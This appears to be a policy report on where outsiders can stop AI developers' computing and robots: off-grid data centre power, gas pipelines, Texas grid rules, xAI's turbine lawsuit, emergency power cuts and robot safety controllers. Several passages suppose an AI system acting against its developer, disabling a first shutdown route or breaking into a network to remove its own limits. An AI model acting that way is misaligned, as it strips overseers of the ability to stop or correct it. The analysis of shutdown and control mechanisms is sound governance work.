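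The extra cost is small compared with the revenue the computers can generate. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid data centre costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing load, and that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt each year. At those figures, the plant would cost about 18 days of revenue. The revenue estimate looks too high for an average gigawatt, since Anthropic's total revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year. Even at $10 billion per gigawatt each year, the plant would cost six months of revenue, and a developer could easily lose more than that by waiting several years for a grid connection.

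The US government has also encouraged developers to find their own power. In early 2026 President Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge", under which AI companies provide, build or buy the energy for their data centres so that other customers don't pay for it. According to Energy-Storage.news, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI all signed. The pledge may be good for household bills, but it also pushes developers towards owning equipment that a utility would otherwise control.

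### A pipeline company in place of a utility

Most on-site plants burn gas or convert it in fuel cells, and the gas usually comes through another company's pipeline. Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico where Oracle will run computers for OpenAI, depends on a 17-mile pipeline called Green Chile that has not been built yet. Cleanview puts the pipeline's cost at $60 million. The project's developers have discussed spending up to $165 billion on the campus.

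The pipeline company, Transwestern, needs to cross New Mexico state land. The state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March 2026, and *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports a second refusal in July. Transwestern then postponed the pipeline's opening from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027, but not enough for the whole campus until mid-2028.

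Oracle had meanwhile replaced the planned gas turbines with 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. Fuel cells make electricity by a chemical reaction and cause less local air pollution, but Oracle's *Setting the record straight on fuel cells and toxic chemicals* (2026) confirms that these still run on pipeline gas. In an October filing, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told federal regulators that the project "cannot function without the pipeline" and asked them to count the campus's emissions when they assess the pipeline (Bowling, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*, 2026).

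The planned gas supply closely matches the campus's planned power capacity. Green Chile would deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm contains about 293 kilowatt-hours of heat, so this is 117 gigawatt-hours a day, or a steady 4.9 gigawatts of heat. If the fuel cells turn half of it into electricity, they produce about 2.4 gigawatts, almost exactly the capacity Oracle has planned. The campus would therefore have to switch off computers if it lost much of its gas.

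Transwestern could also reverse this calculation and use its own meter readings to estimate how much electricity the campus was producing, which is most of what an electric utility would have learned. It would know no more than a utility about which models were running. Behind-the-meter power therefore moves this information, and the ability to stop the supply, from an electric utility to a gas company.

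However, the gas company would probably take longer than an electric utility to stop a data centre. A utility can cut grid power at once by opening a switch, although batteries and backup generators may keep the computers running. If a pipeline company closes a valve, the plant can still burn the gas left in the pipe, and some sites also store liquefied gas or have engines that can burn a second fuel. VoltaGrid can also deliver compressed gas by truck until a pipeline is ready, though a gigawatt campus could hardly run that way for long.

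A pipeline company has no more reason than a utility to ask whether a model is safe. It earns money by delivering gas, and a "firm" contract commits it to deliver up to an agreed daily amount. When the pipeline is full, it can cut off customers on cheaper "interruptible" contracts, but that has nothing to do with what they compute. Garcia Richard did delay an AI campus, but over water, emissions and the lack of benefit to state land, and before the computers were running.

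A developer can also take over the last stretch of pipeline. In Texas, Crusoe applied to build its own 16-inch gas line to the Abilene plant. This would remove one outside company from the site, but Crusoe would still have to get gas from a larger network. Control of that network may be fairly concentrated. Energy Transfer owns Transwestern and has the gas contract with Nexus Hubbard, and one of its subsidiaries is building the pipeline for Hyperion's power plants. A government that wanted to act through fuel suppliers might therefore need to deal with only a few companies, much as it does with chips.

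### Machines, mechanics and nuclear fuel

Developers also depend on the companies that make generators. Because data centres compete with utilities for gas turbines, manufacturers have no free delivery slots until after 2030. Holbrook and colleagues found one buyer who paid 16% above the fixed price to take over someone else's slot, or 46% once all costs were included.

Turbine makers can't hold developers back as effectively as TSMC could, because other machines do the same job. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes how OpenAI's partners responded when turbines became scarce: they ordered more than 670 piston engines for Stargate Frontier and then chose fuel cells for Project Jupiter. The number of manufacturers with large orders from off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year, so no single manufacturer could stop the industry by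 refusing to sell.

After delivery, a manufacturer can influence the owner mainly through maintenance. A Caterpillar engine needs its first large overhaul after about 20,000 hours, or two and a half years of nearly constant use. Refusing to supply spare parts would make the plant less reliable over months and years, which is too slow to help in an emergency. Bloom does most of the installation and maintenance of its fuel cells itself, so its technicians could presumably shut them down quickly if they had a reason to and the customer let them in.

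Nuclear plants depend more on outsiders than gas plants do. To restart a closed reactor, the owner has to find trained staff, obtain fuel and persuade the NRC to restore its operating licence. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) describes plans to restart three plants, including Three Mile Island, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. The Palisades plant in Michigan was closest to doing so, but in August 2026 its owner paused fuel loading after a fuel assembly tilted.

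The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can keep an unsafe reactor closed, which gives it much stronger authority than anyone who oversees AI models. But it regulates the reactor and has no authority over what customers do with the electricity. Even if Three Mile Island had to close again, Microsoft's data centres would use other power from the grid.

### The grid as backup

Off-grid campuses have trouble matching the grid's reliability. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect to have power 99% or 99.9% of the time on their own generators, and a tenth of the downtime if they add a grid connection. A campus is without power for more than three and a half days a year at 99%, nearly nine hours at 99.9%, and less than one hour at 99.99%. Axios reports that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, and that a small off-grid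 data centre in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours and had to use diesel generators.

The spinning mass of a large grid's many generators also smooths out sudden changes in demand. During training, thousands of accelerators start and stop calculating together, and at xAI's first Memphis data centre demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. On a small private grid, such jumps can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI added 150 megawatts of batteries. The site now also has a grid connection.

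Many other developers also plan to connect to the grid eventually and keep their generators as backup. The utility can then see part of the site's power use again, but disconnecting the site may no longer stop it. Holbrook and colleagues consider a campus that needs 1,000 megawatts. If it had 250 megawatts of its own generation and the utility disconnected it, it would have to shut down three-quarters of its load but could still run about 110,000 GB300s. If it had 1,200 megawatts, it could keep everything running, and an outsider who wanted to stop it would also have to cut off its gas.

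## Grid operators, environmental permits and the courts

An electric utility can refuse or delay a data centre's connection, attach conditions to it, order the site to use less power, or disconnect it. It can usually do this without going to court and, unlike a chip supplier, it can affect computers that are already running. But these powers exist to protect the grid. A utility may act when electricity is short, when equipment is dangerous or when a customer doesn't pay, but not because of how an AI system behaves.

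### Connection, curtailment and disconnection

American utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their area on fair terms, so they can't turn a data centre away because they distrust its owner. They can delay its connection until the lines and transformers are ready. They can also require the developer to pay for new equipment, leave a deposit or accept curtailment, in which a large electricity user must cut its demand when ordered to or has it cut automatically.

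Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, power plants may disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. The grid operator, which manages the flow of power across a region, can prevent a collapse by ordering utilities to cut off some customers, a step called load shedding. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, and millions of homes lost power.

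### Texas Senate Bill 6

Under Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, large data centres in Texas must share in such cuts. The law applies to new customers that need at least 75 megawatts, enough to run about 33,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Before connecting, a customer must pay at least $100,000 for a study of its effect on the grid, show that it controls the site and provide financial security. It must also disclose whether it is seeking a similar connection elsewhere in Texas, because developers often file several requests for one project and planners can't tell which are real.

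The customer must also disclose any backup generators that could meet at least half of its electricity demand. This would help anyone planning to shut the site down see how much of it could keep running without the grid.

Before connecting a customer after 31 December 2025, the utility must have equipment and procedures in place to disconnect that customer remotely during load shedding. Some people call this a "kill switch". Certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities are exempt.

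In an emergency, ERCOT would first use the reserves it has paid for, which can include large customers that agreed in advance to reduce their demand. If those run out, it can direct other large customers, through their utilities, to start their backup generators or use less power. If the grid is still short of power, ERCOT orders load shedding, and the utilities can disconnect the data centres remotely.

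A data centre does everything ERCOT needs by switching to its own generators, even if its computers keep running. A utility that used the remote switch because of a report about a dangerous model would be acting outside the law and could owe the customer a large sum. Texas would need a new legal power to stop data centres for other reasons, but the equipment would already be installed.

Senate Bill 6 also covers co-location, in which a data centre takes power directly from a plant next door. The state's Public Utility Commission must approve any such arrangement between a large new customer and an existing power plant, after ERCOT has studied it. The commission can refuse, or require the data centre to cut its demand in an emergency so that the plant can supply the grid. If it doesn't decide within 180 days, the arrangement goes ahead.

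The law largely does not apply to a campus that never connects to the grid. If Stargate Frontier runs entirely on VoltaGrid's engines, it will not need a connection study, and no utility will be able to cut its power remotely. In that case, the main state permission it needs for its power supply is the air permit for the engines.

### Federal rules for large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, but states have traditionally decided how utilities connect their customers. Most of Texas is outside FERC's authority because its grid is largely separate from those of neighbouring states.

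FERC has already made one developer change its plans. In November 2024 it rejected an agreement that would have raised the amount of power the Susquehanna nuclear plant could supply directly to an adjacent Amazon data centre from 300 to 480 megawatts. Other utilities had objected that the data centre would benefit from the grid without paying its share, and the commission was not convinced that the arrangement needed special terms. In 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, agreed to send the power over the grid.

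In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, to write clearer rules for co-location. PJM must let co-located data centres choose how much grid power they can rely on, and the options must include service that PJM may interrupt.

In October 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider a broader proposal, under which it would take charge of connecting customers above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system. A data centre would pay for all the grid upgrades it needed. Its connection would be studied faster if it let the grid operator limit its power use when necessary. A data centre with its own power plant would get the faster study if it accepted those limits and also let the operator call on the plant. Wright asked for a decision by 30 April 2026. FERC was still considering the proposal at the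 end of 2025, and its terms may have changed since.

This suggests how a government could gain more control, although none of it concerns what a data centre computes. Developers are so eager to connect quickly that they may let an outsider cut their power in return. A safety law could similarly offer faster connection to developers that accept inspections or a tested shutdown procedure.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

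Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus data centre in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Rather than wait for more grid power, it made up the shortfall with gas turbines on trailers. In a statement relayed by Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines, says that xAI ran at least 35 of them without air permits. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, after the data centre had been running for most of a year.

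That same month, xAI turned to a site in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2, less than ten miles away on the Tennessee side of the state line. According to the *Complaint* (2026) later filed in court by the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, an xAI vice president wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about the plan on 25 July. The regulator replied on 29 July, and the first three turbines were on the site on 1 August.

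In that reply, the regulator told xAI that it needed no air permits. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The plant grew to 18 turbines by the end of October and 27 by early January 2026. Together, the 27 turbines could produce 495 megawatts (14 at 13 megawatts each, four at 22 and nine at 25).

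On 17 January Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster (post reproduced in TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*). The 27 turbines could supply less than half a gigawatt, so either the site had other power or it was using much less than Musk's figure.

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. A plant like Southaven counts as one if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The company has to use the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment before regulators grant the permit. The NAACP estimated in April 2026 that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. That is nearly seven times the threshold. Only the 14 smallest turbines had the catalytic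 equipment that removes much of these gases.

These estimates describe what the turbines could emit, and they rise with the number of turbines.

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Alleged potential emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | No estimate |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | No estimate |
| April 2026 | 27 | About 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 580 of carbon monoxide, 180 of fine particles and 19 of formaldehyde |
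| June 2026 | 57 | No estimate |
| October 2026 | 69 | Over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 of formaldehyde, probably for the larger fleet |

The June count comes from court filings described in the Mississippi Free Press article *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit* (2026), and the October count comes from Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The last emissions figures come from the Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, published after a court ruling on 30 October. They are about two and a half to three times the April figures, which is consistent with the fleet's growth of just over two and a half times.

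xAI denies that the turbines have made the air unsafe. It points out that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The NAACP counters that monitors in the area have recorded more ozone than the standard allows for several years.

### The EPA's rule and Mississippi's permit

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weakened xAI's case that the turbines were exempt. It announced new rules for stationary turbines and made clear that putting a turbine on a trailer does not exempt it. TechSpot reported this as the end of xAI's loophole, but the principle was not entirely new. The earlier federal rule already defined a turbine as stationary if it didn't propel itself while working, even if mounted on a vehicle.

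*Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, another legal group that represents the NAACP, includes thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines still running nearly two weeks after the EPA's announcement. But Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) argued in April that the new rules had not yet taken effect, and that the NAACP might have nothing to enforce if no permit requirement applied to temporary turbines.

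Meanwhile, xAI sought permits for a permanent plant on the same site. Hundreds of people attended the state's public hearing in Southaven on 17 February. In March, the state approved 41 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The permits did not cover the temporary turbines, which xAI wanted to use until the permanent plant was ready. According to DeSoto County News, the plant will be ready in early 2027. Because of the delay, the state has already let some temporary turbines stay five months beyond the original 12.

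### A lawsuit by the neighbours

Mississippi had decided that the temporary turbines needed no permit, and the EPA had not taken xAI to court. But the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. The NAACP, which has members living near the plant, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, to require better pollution controls and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day.

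A year of penalties at that rate would total about $45 million. Daly and Condon (2026), in *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, describe the project as a $20 billion data centre, so the penalties would be less than 0.25 per cent of its cost. The total could be higher if the court counted several violations a day, but an order to switch off the turbines would still matter far more to xAI.

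On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the turbines while the case continued. It argued that machines weighing 200,000 pounds each and measuring over 100 feet long are not mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). In June residents filed a separate lawsuit about the noise.

### The Justice Department and Grok's military use

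The federal government then tried to end the NAACP's case. On 15 June, the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asking to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and immediately drop it. The Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizen suit at any time, and a plaintiff can usually drop a case before the defendant has formally answered. The department argued that it could therefore drop the case for everyone, including the NAACP. It also argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, and that a private lawsuit against the government's wishes would interfere with that power.

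Coleman (2026), in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, sees several weaknesses in this theory. Under the Clean Air Act, the government can already displace a citizen suit if it or the state is "diligently prosecuting" the violation, but neither was. The department relied on a Supreme Court case about the False Claims Act, under which private citizens sue people who defraud the government. But that law expressly lets the government end a case over the citizen's objection, and its plaintiffs, unlike those under the Clean Air Act, don't need to have suffered any harm.

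The department's reasons for wanting the case to end were largely military. It attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called the continued operation of xAI's chatbot Grok "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley wrote that Grok was one of only three AI models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He said it had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours in Operation Epic Fury, during the war with Iran.

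The government made the military argument first, and xAI later used it too. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that the company wrote in a brief to a federal appeals court on 12 October that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations". The argument may overstate what a shutdown at Southaven would have done. Stanley warned about the military's ability to deploy, refine and upgrade Grok, and the copies on classified networks may well run on other computers.

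Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also supported dismissal. So did Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, although his agency had undermined xAI's exemption in January. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the Justice Department added Zeldin's support in July to correct an apparent mistake in its motion.

Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case in October but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let citizens sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act (quoted in Lin). The government then asked the court on 23 October to declare that the lawsuit could not proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

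### xAI's arguments and the judge's answers

xAI had filed its own motion to dismiss in June, and Brown rejected it on 30 October. Its main argument was that the turbines were mobile and so exempt, as the state regulator had told it. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of this view, but held that the court was free to disagree. Mississippi's air pollution plan adopts federal definitions, and under those the plant is not a mobile source. The regulator's letter might still help xAI to argue for a smaller penalty.

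xAI also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue on its members' behalf, and that states have the main responsibility for applying federal air standards. Brown found that the Act did give the NAACP the right to sue. In her October ruling on the government's motion, she had already rejected the idea that official enforcement leaves no room for citizens.

xAI's broadest argument was constitutional. If only the executive branch can enforce federal law, then Congress had no power to let citizens sue polluters at all. Brown answered that such plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, and so "are not exercising the federal government's executive power". She also rejected a related argument that Congress had improperly handed government power to private parties. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) notes that other companies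 have tried to attack citizen suits in this way, including in two cases that the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2025.

The ruling came nearly six months after the NAACP asked for an injunction. It lets the case proceed but doesn't order xAI to switch anything off or decide whether the company broke the law.

### What xAI gained and what it exposed

xAI gained a great deal of time by building first. Brown's ruling came 15 months after the first turbines reached Southaven. While the lawsuit was under way, the reported number of temporary turbines rose from 27 to 69, although xAI says that nearly a dozen have gone, and the higher count may include some of those. If the permanent plant opens on time in early 2027, xAI may no longer need the temporary turbines by the time a court orders it to stop them. A developer willing to risk a fine can therefore run its models for more than a year before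 any outsider stops the power.

However, owning a power plant gave outsiders leverage over xAI that they would otherwise have lacked. The company had to apply for permits, face a public hearing and defend itself in federal court. The NAACP used emails between the state regulator and xAI's consultants to establish the turbines' model and capacity and when each of the first 18 arrived. Aerial photographs confirmed the numbers, and a thermal camera showed that at least nine of 18 turbines were running on 31 October 2025. Outsiders rarely learn this much about how quickly a developer is adding computing power.

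If xAI had bought the power from a utility, public procedures would still have applied, as they did for Meta in Louisiana. But in Meta's case the utility, Entergy, would be responsible for the pollution, and a court order shutting down one of Entergy's plants would not necessarily affect Meta's computers, which could use other power from the grid. Because xAI runs its own plant, a similar order could directly affect its data centre.

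Vertical integration moved much of the outside control over xAI's electricity from the utility to environmental regulators and judges. They are slower than a utility but more independent of the developer, since they don't earn money by selling it power. A judge let xAI's neighbours sue even though the governor and the federal government sided with the company.

However, the case concerns only air pollution. If xAI loses, the court can order it to clean up or stop the turbines, but the Clean Air Act gives the court no power to make xAI test Grok. If xAI runs a permitted plant within its emission limits, neighbours will have little basis for a similar lawsuit, whatever Grok does. Environmental law can slow a careless developer down, as it did here, but for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

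### Cutting the power as an emergency stop

xAI's own lawyers have argued that losing power would stop its AI. They told the appeals court that Grok "would effectively cease to function" if the NAACP got its injunction. They had every reason to make a shutdown sound drastic, but a large data centre obviously can't run without most of its electricity. They also said that the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Cutting the power to stop one model could therefore interrupt others that were doing nothing wrong.

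At a data centre connected to the grid, batteries typically keep the computers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and many sites store enough fuel to run the generators for a day or more. Machines used for training sometimes have less backup, because a training run can resume from a saved copy. An emergency stop would have to cut power from the batteries and generators as well as the grid, and somebody would have to know which machines each source supplied.

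Suddenly disconnecting a large data centre can also endanger the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. This left the grid with too much electricity, and its operators had to bring the voltage back down. A grid operator asked to disconnect a gigawatt campus would therefore probably want to do it in stages, which would take longer and might warn whoever was inside.

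Cutting the power also leaves the model's weights intact in storage. The developer could restart the model when power returned, so investigators would need to secure the site in the meantime. A power cut would not affect copies elsewhere, so it would work best against a large training run, or against a system that needed a whole campus and had not yet spread to other sites.

If a campus can run entirely on its own generators, the developer's staff can stop an AI system that is acting against the company without involving a utility, but they need a way to do it by hand that doesn't depend on the company's computer network. A developer worried about losing control still has a reason to keep a connection to an outside utility, as a second way to stop the system if it has disabled the first.

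If the developer is reckless, outsiders can turn only to the gas supplier or a court. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes without first hearing the other side, so courts can move faster than they did in Mississippi. But a judge can only act on a legal claim. The NAACP had one because the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue over missing permits, and no federal law gives people a comparable right to sue over a dangerous model.

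The federal government might step in, but in Mississippi it fought to keep the power on because its armed forces use Grok. It might well decide differently if Grok were the danger. Officials would still have to weigh the risk against losing a system they had described as essential in wartime, and they might have only hours to decide.

A workable emergency stop would need a law that names an official who can order it, sets out what evidence that official needs and requires developers to practise the procedure. The law could borrow the remote switch from Senate Bill 6 and extend it to generators on campuses with no grid connection. Hackers would then have a reason to attack the switch, and a false alarm could cost the developer and its customers a lot of money. Stationing inspectors at the largest sites, with the authority to have the power cut by hand, could reduce both risks, but they would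 need to be there before anything went wrong.

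## Robots made by AI developers and the regulators who can stop them

Cutting the power to a data centre doesn't necessarily stop a mobile robot, which carries its own battery. A robot whose model runs in the data centre loses its instructions and should halt, but one whose model runs on an onboard computer can continue until its battery is flat, which usually takes a few hours for a humanoid. Stopping it sooner requires access to the robot or authority over the company operating it. Governments have more practice at stopping dangerous machines than at stopping AI models, since they have regulated such machines for well over a century.

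### From camera image to motor command

Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model, which is related to the models behind chatbots but produces movements instead of words. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the bread in the toaster", and often outputs a target position for each joint. A motor controller then works out how much current each motor needs and corrects it hundreds of times a second or more.

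Large models are too slow to direct every small movement of a robot. When Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it split the work between a large model in a data centre and a smaller program on the robot. The system took about a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into a command, but it delivered 50 commands a second because it sent them in short sequences. The robot therefore needs at least a dozen commands queued (0.25 × 50 = 12.5) and always acts on slightly old information. DeepMind has since added a version that runs entirely on the robot, which removes the network delay but also means that the robot can't be stopped from the data centre.

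### Limits in the model, the controller and the stop button

The model is the only part of the robot that can take a task's purpose into account, so it can refuse a dangerous instruction or avoid leaving a glass on the edge of a table. But it can misread a scene, and a cleverly worded instruction may get past its training, so engineers don't rely on it alone to prevent injuries.

A separate safety controller checks the robot's speed, force and position, and slows or stops the robot if any of them passes a limit. It does this without any information about the task. Industrial standards commonly require such a controller to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous use. Engineers can show that a simple circuit with known parts meets this requirement, but this is much harder to show for a model with billions of weights, whose mistakes depend on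 its input.

Speed is another reason to keep the controller separate. A robot has to start stopping while a person is still at least this far away:

*S* = *h* × (*r* + *s*) + *v* × *r* + *b*

Here *h* is the person's walking speed, *v* is the robot's speed, *r* is its reaction time, *s* is its stopping time and *b* is its braking distance. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, stopping in 0.35 seconds over about 0.18 metres. If the robot relies on a model that takes 0.25 seconds to respond, it needs about 1.4 metres between itself and the person. With a controller that reacts in 0.05 seconds, it needs about 0.9 metres. If the connection to a model in a data centre fails, the model may not react at all.

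The last resort is a physical stop, usually a red button. On a robot arm bolted to the floor, pressing it cuts the power and locks the brakes. A humanoid would fall over if its power were cut this way, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. It may have to crouch or sit down before the power goes off, so its balancing software must keep working during an emergency stop, even if that software caused the emergency.

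These layers also offer some protection against a model that acts against its developer, provided the model can't change them. If a company sends updates to the model and the safety controller over the same network, a model that has broken into that network can more easily remove its own limits.

### OpenAI's return to robotics

OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2021, after training a robotic hand called Dactyl to solve a Rubik's Cube. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said it did so because it couldn't get enough real-world data to train capable robots, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language analysis *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*. In 2023, OpenAI's startup fund led a $23.5 million investment round in the Norwegian robotics company 1X. The following year, OpenAI joined a $675 million round for the American company Figure and agreed to develop models for Figure's humanoid robots.

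In February 2025 OpenAI opened a laboratory in San Francisco to collect the data it had lacked. Workers steer robotic arms through household jobs, such as folding clothes or putting a rubber duck in a cup, while computers record the images and movements. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reported roughly 100 data collectors in January 2026, and its sources called the work exploratory. According to the Chinese analysis, the laboratory started with about 100 and has more than quadrupled, so one of the two accounts is probably based on a misreading of the same figure.

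OpenAI's robotics work now appears to go beyond exploration. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has confirmed that the company is developing a humanoid and expects "a cool demo in 2027", according to bdnews24.com's *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI was advertising 27 robotics jobs, including four for engineers to work on actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move a robot's joints. Guy Hoffman, a robotics professor at Cornell University, read all 27 advertisements and concluded that OpenAI was building a team to design custom robots, though it would probably buy ready-made cameras and other sensors. OpenAI has also leased a 202,000-square-foot warehouse in Richmond, California, with an electricity supply large enough for a small data centre.

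But none of the advertisements gives a production target, a price or a delivery date. TMTPost suspects that OpenAI mainly wants the robots to collect data for its models, and that it wants better motors because they produce cleaner recordings. This is speculation, though it fits OpenAI's factory-like data collection.

Ticong, in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, considers OpenAI's first public target, infrastructure work, more modest than those of its humanoid competitors. גינזבורג (2026), in *ChatGPT מקבל גוף*, expects the robots to start in factories and data centres, and perhaps reach private homes later. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that Altman has since said OpenAI will direct its robotics programme towards building data centres. Starting there makes commercial sense and keeps early mistakes away from children and pets, but it also means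 that almost no one outside the company would see those mistakes.

### Demonstrations, pilots and working robots

A demonstration shows that a robot did something at least once, perhaps after many failed attempts or with a person steering it from another room. In a pilot, the robot does real work for a limited time under close supervision. In a working deployment, a business depends on it every day. Announcements often don't distinguish between these stages, which makes robots seem closer to general use than they are.

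Amazon has far more robots at work than other AI developers do. By July 2025 it had deployed more than a million in its warehouses, many of which it designs and builds itself. Most carry shelves or parcels along planned routes, and many work in areas closed to people. Amazon's AI model directs their traffic, but a robot that only moves shelves can't do much else if its software fails. More flexible machines, such as Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, make up a small part of the fleet.

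Tesla is the most vertically integrated company building humanoids. It designs the motors, hands, battery, computer and model for its Optimus robot. At a public event in 2024, however, people remotely controlled much of what the robots did. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla was not yet using Optimus in its factories in any material way. According to Ticong, Tesla is preparing production lines. It still depends on outside suppliers for materials, and Musk said in 2025 that Chinese export controls on the magnets in Optimus's motors had affected production. China could therefore slow the programme, though it imposed those controls during a trade dispute and not out of concern about robots.

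Unlike Tesla, Google DeepMind supplies models and works with companies that build the robots' bodies, including Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid, and Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas. Meta is at an earlier stage. In 2025 it showed that V-JEPA 2, a model trained mostly on video and on only 62 hours of robot data, could plan simple movements for robotic arms in a laboratory. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has talked about licensing robot software to other manufacturers.

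| Company | What it makes itself | Where it relies on others | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Warehouse robots and their software | Parts; some robots bought in | Working deployment, over a million robots |
| Tesla | Nearly all of Optimus, including the model | Magnets and other materials | Limited factory trials |
| Google DeepMind | Robot models | Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and others for bodies | Demonstrations and partners' pilots |
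| OpenAI | Robot models; now designing actuators | Sensors, manufacturing | Laboratory work; humanoid demonstration expected in 2027 |
| Meta | Research models | Robot bodies | Laboratory demonstrations |

Apart from Amazon's, these programmes are still small, but the market is growing fast. Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots were 272% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* (Koetsier, 2026).

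### A robot maker that can turn down a model

The robot maker Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, a year after signing it. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, argued that a company can't outsource a robot's AI, for the same reason it can't outsource the hardware. His reasons were technical and commercial, but the episode shows that a robot maker can drop even a leading AI developer and keep building robots.

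An independent robot maker has more influence over a model than a chip supplier does. It usually writes the software for the safety controller, so it decides how fast and how hard the model may move the robot. It can test a new version of the model before installing it and go back to the old one if the robots start making more emergency stops. After delivery, it repairs and updates the robots and keeps records of what they did. It also has a strong reason to be careful, because an injured worker may well sue the company whose name is on the robot.

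This independence is only partial, because Google has invested in Apptronik and OpenAI's fund still owns shares in 1X. A robot's maker also looks mostly for physical hazards such as collisions. A robot that unplugs the wrong server can stay within its speed and force limits, so a maker watching its movements would have no reason to step in.

When one company makes both the model and the robot, a safety engineer who distrusts a new model has to persuade the same management that wants to release it, and the records of near misses stay inside the company. But the company's engineers can examine the whole system, whereas two separate companies may each blame the other's part when something goes wrong. As with meters built into chips, losing the check from a separate robot maker matters most when the company is in a hurry, since a company whose model is acting against it wants strict limits anyway.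 An outside laboratory could replace part of that check by testing the robot's controller and confirming that the model can't alter the controller's software.

### Workplace inspectors, machinery rules and recalls

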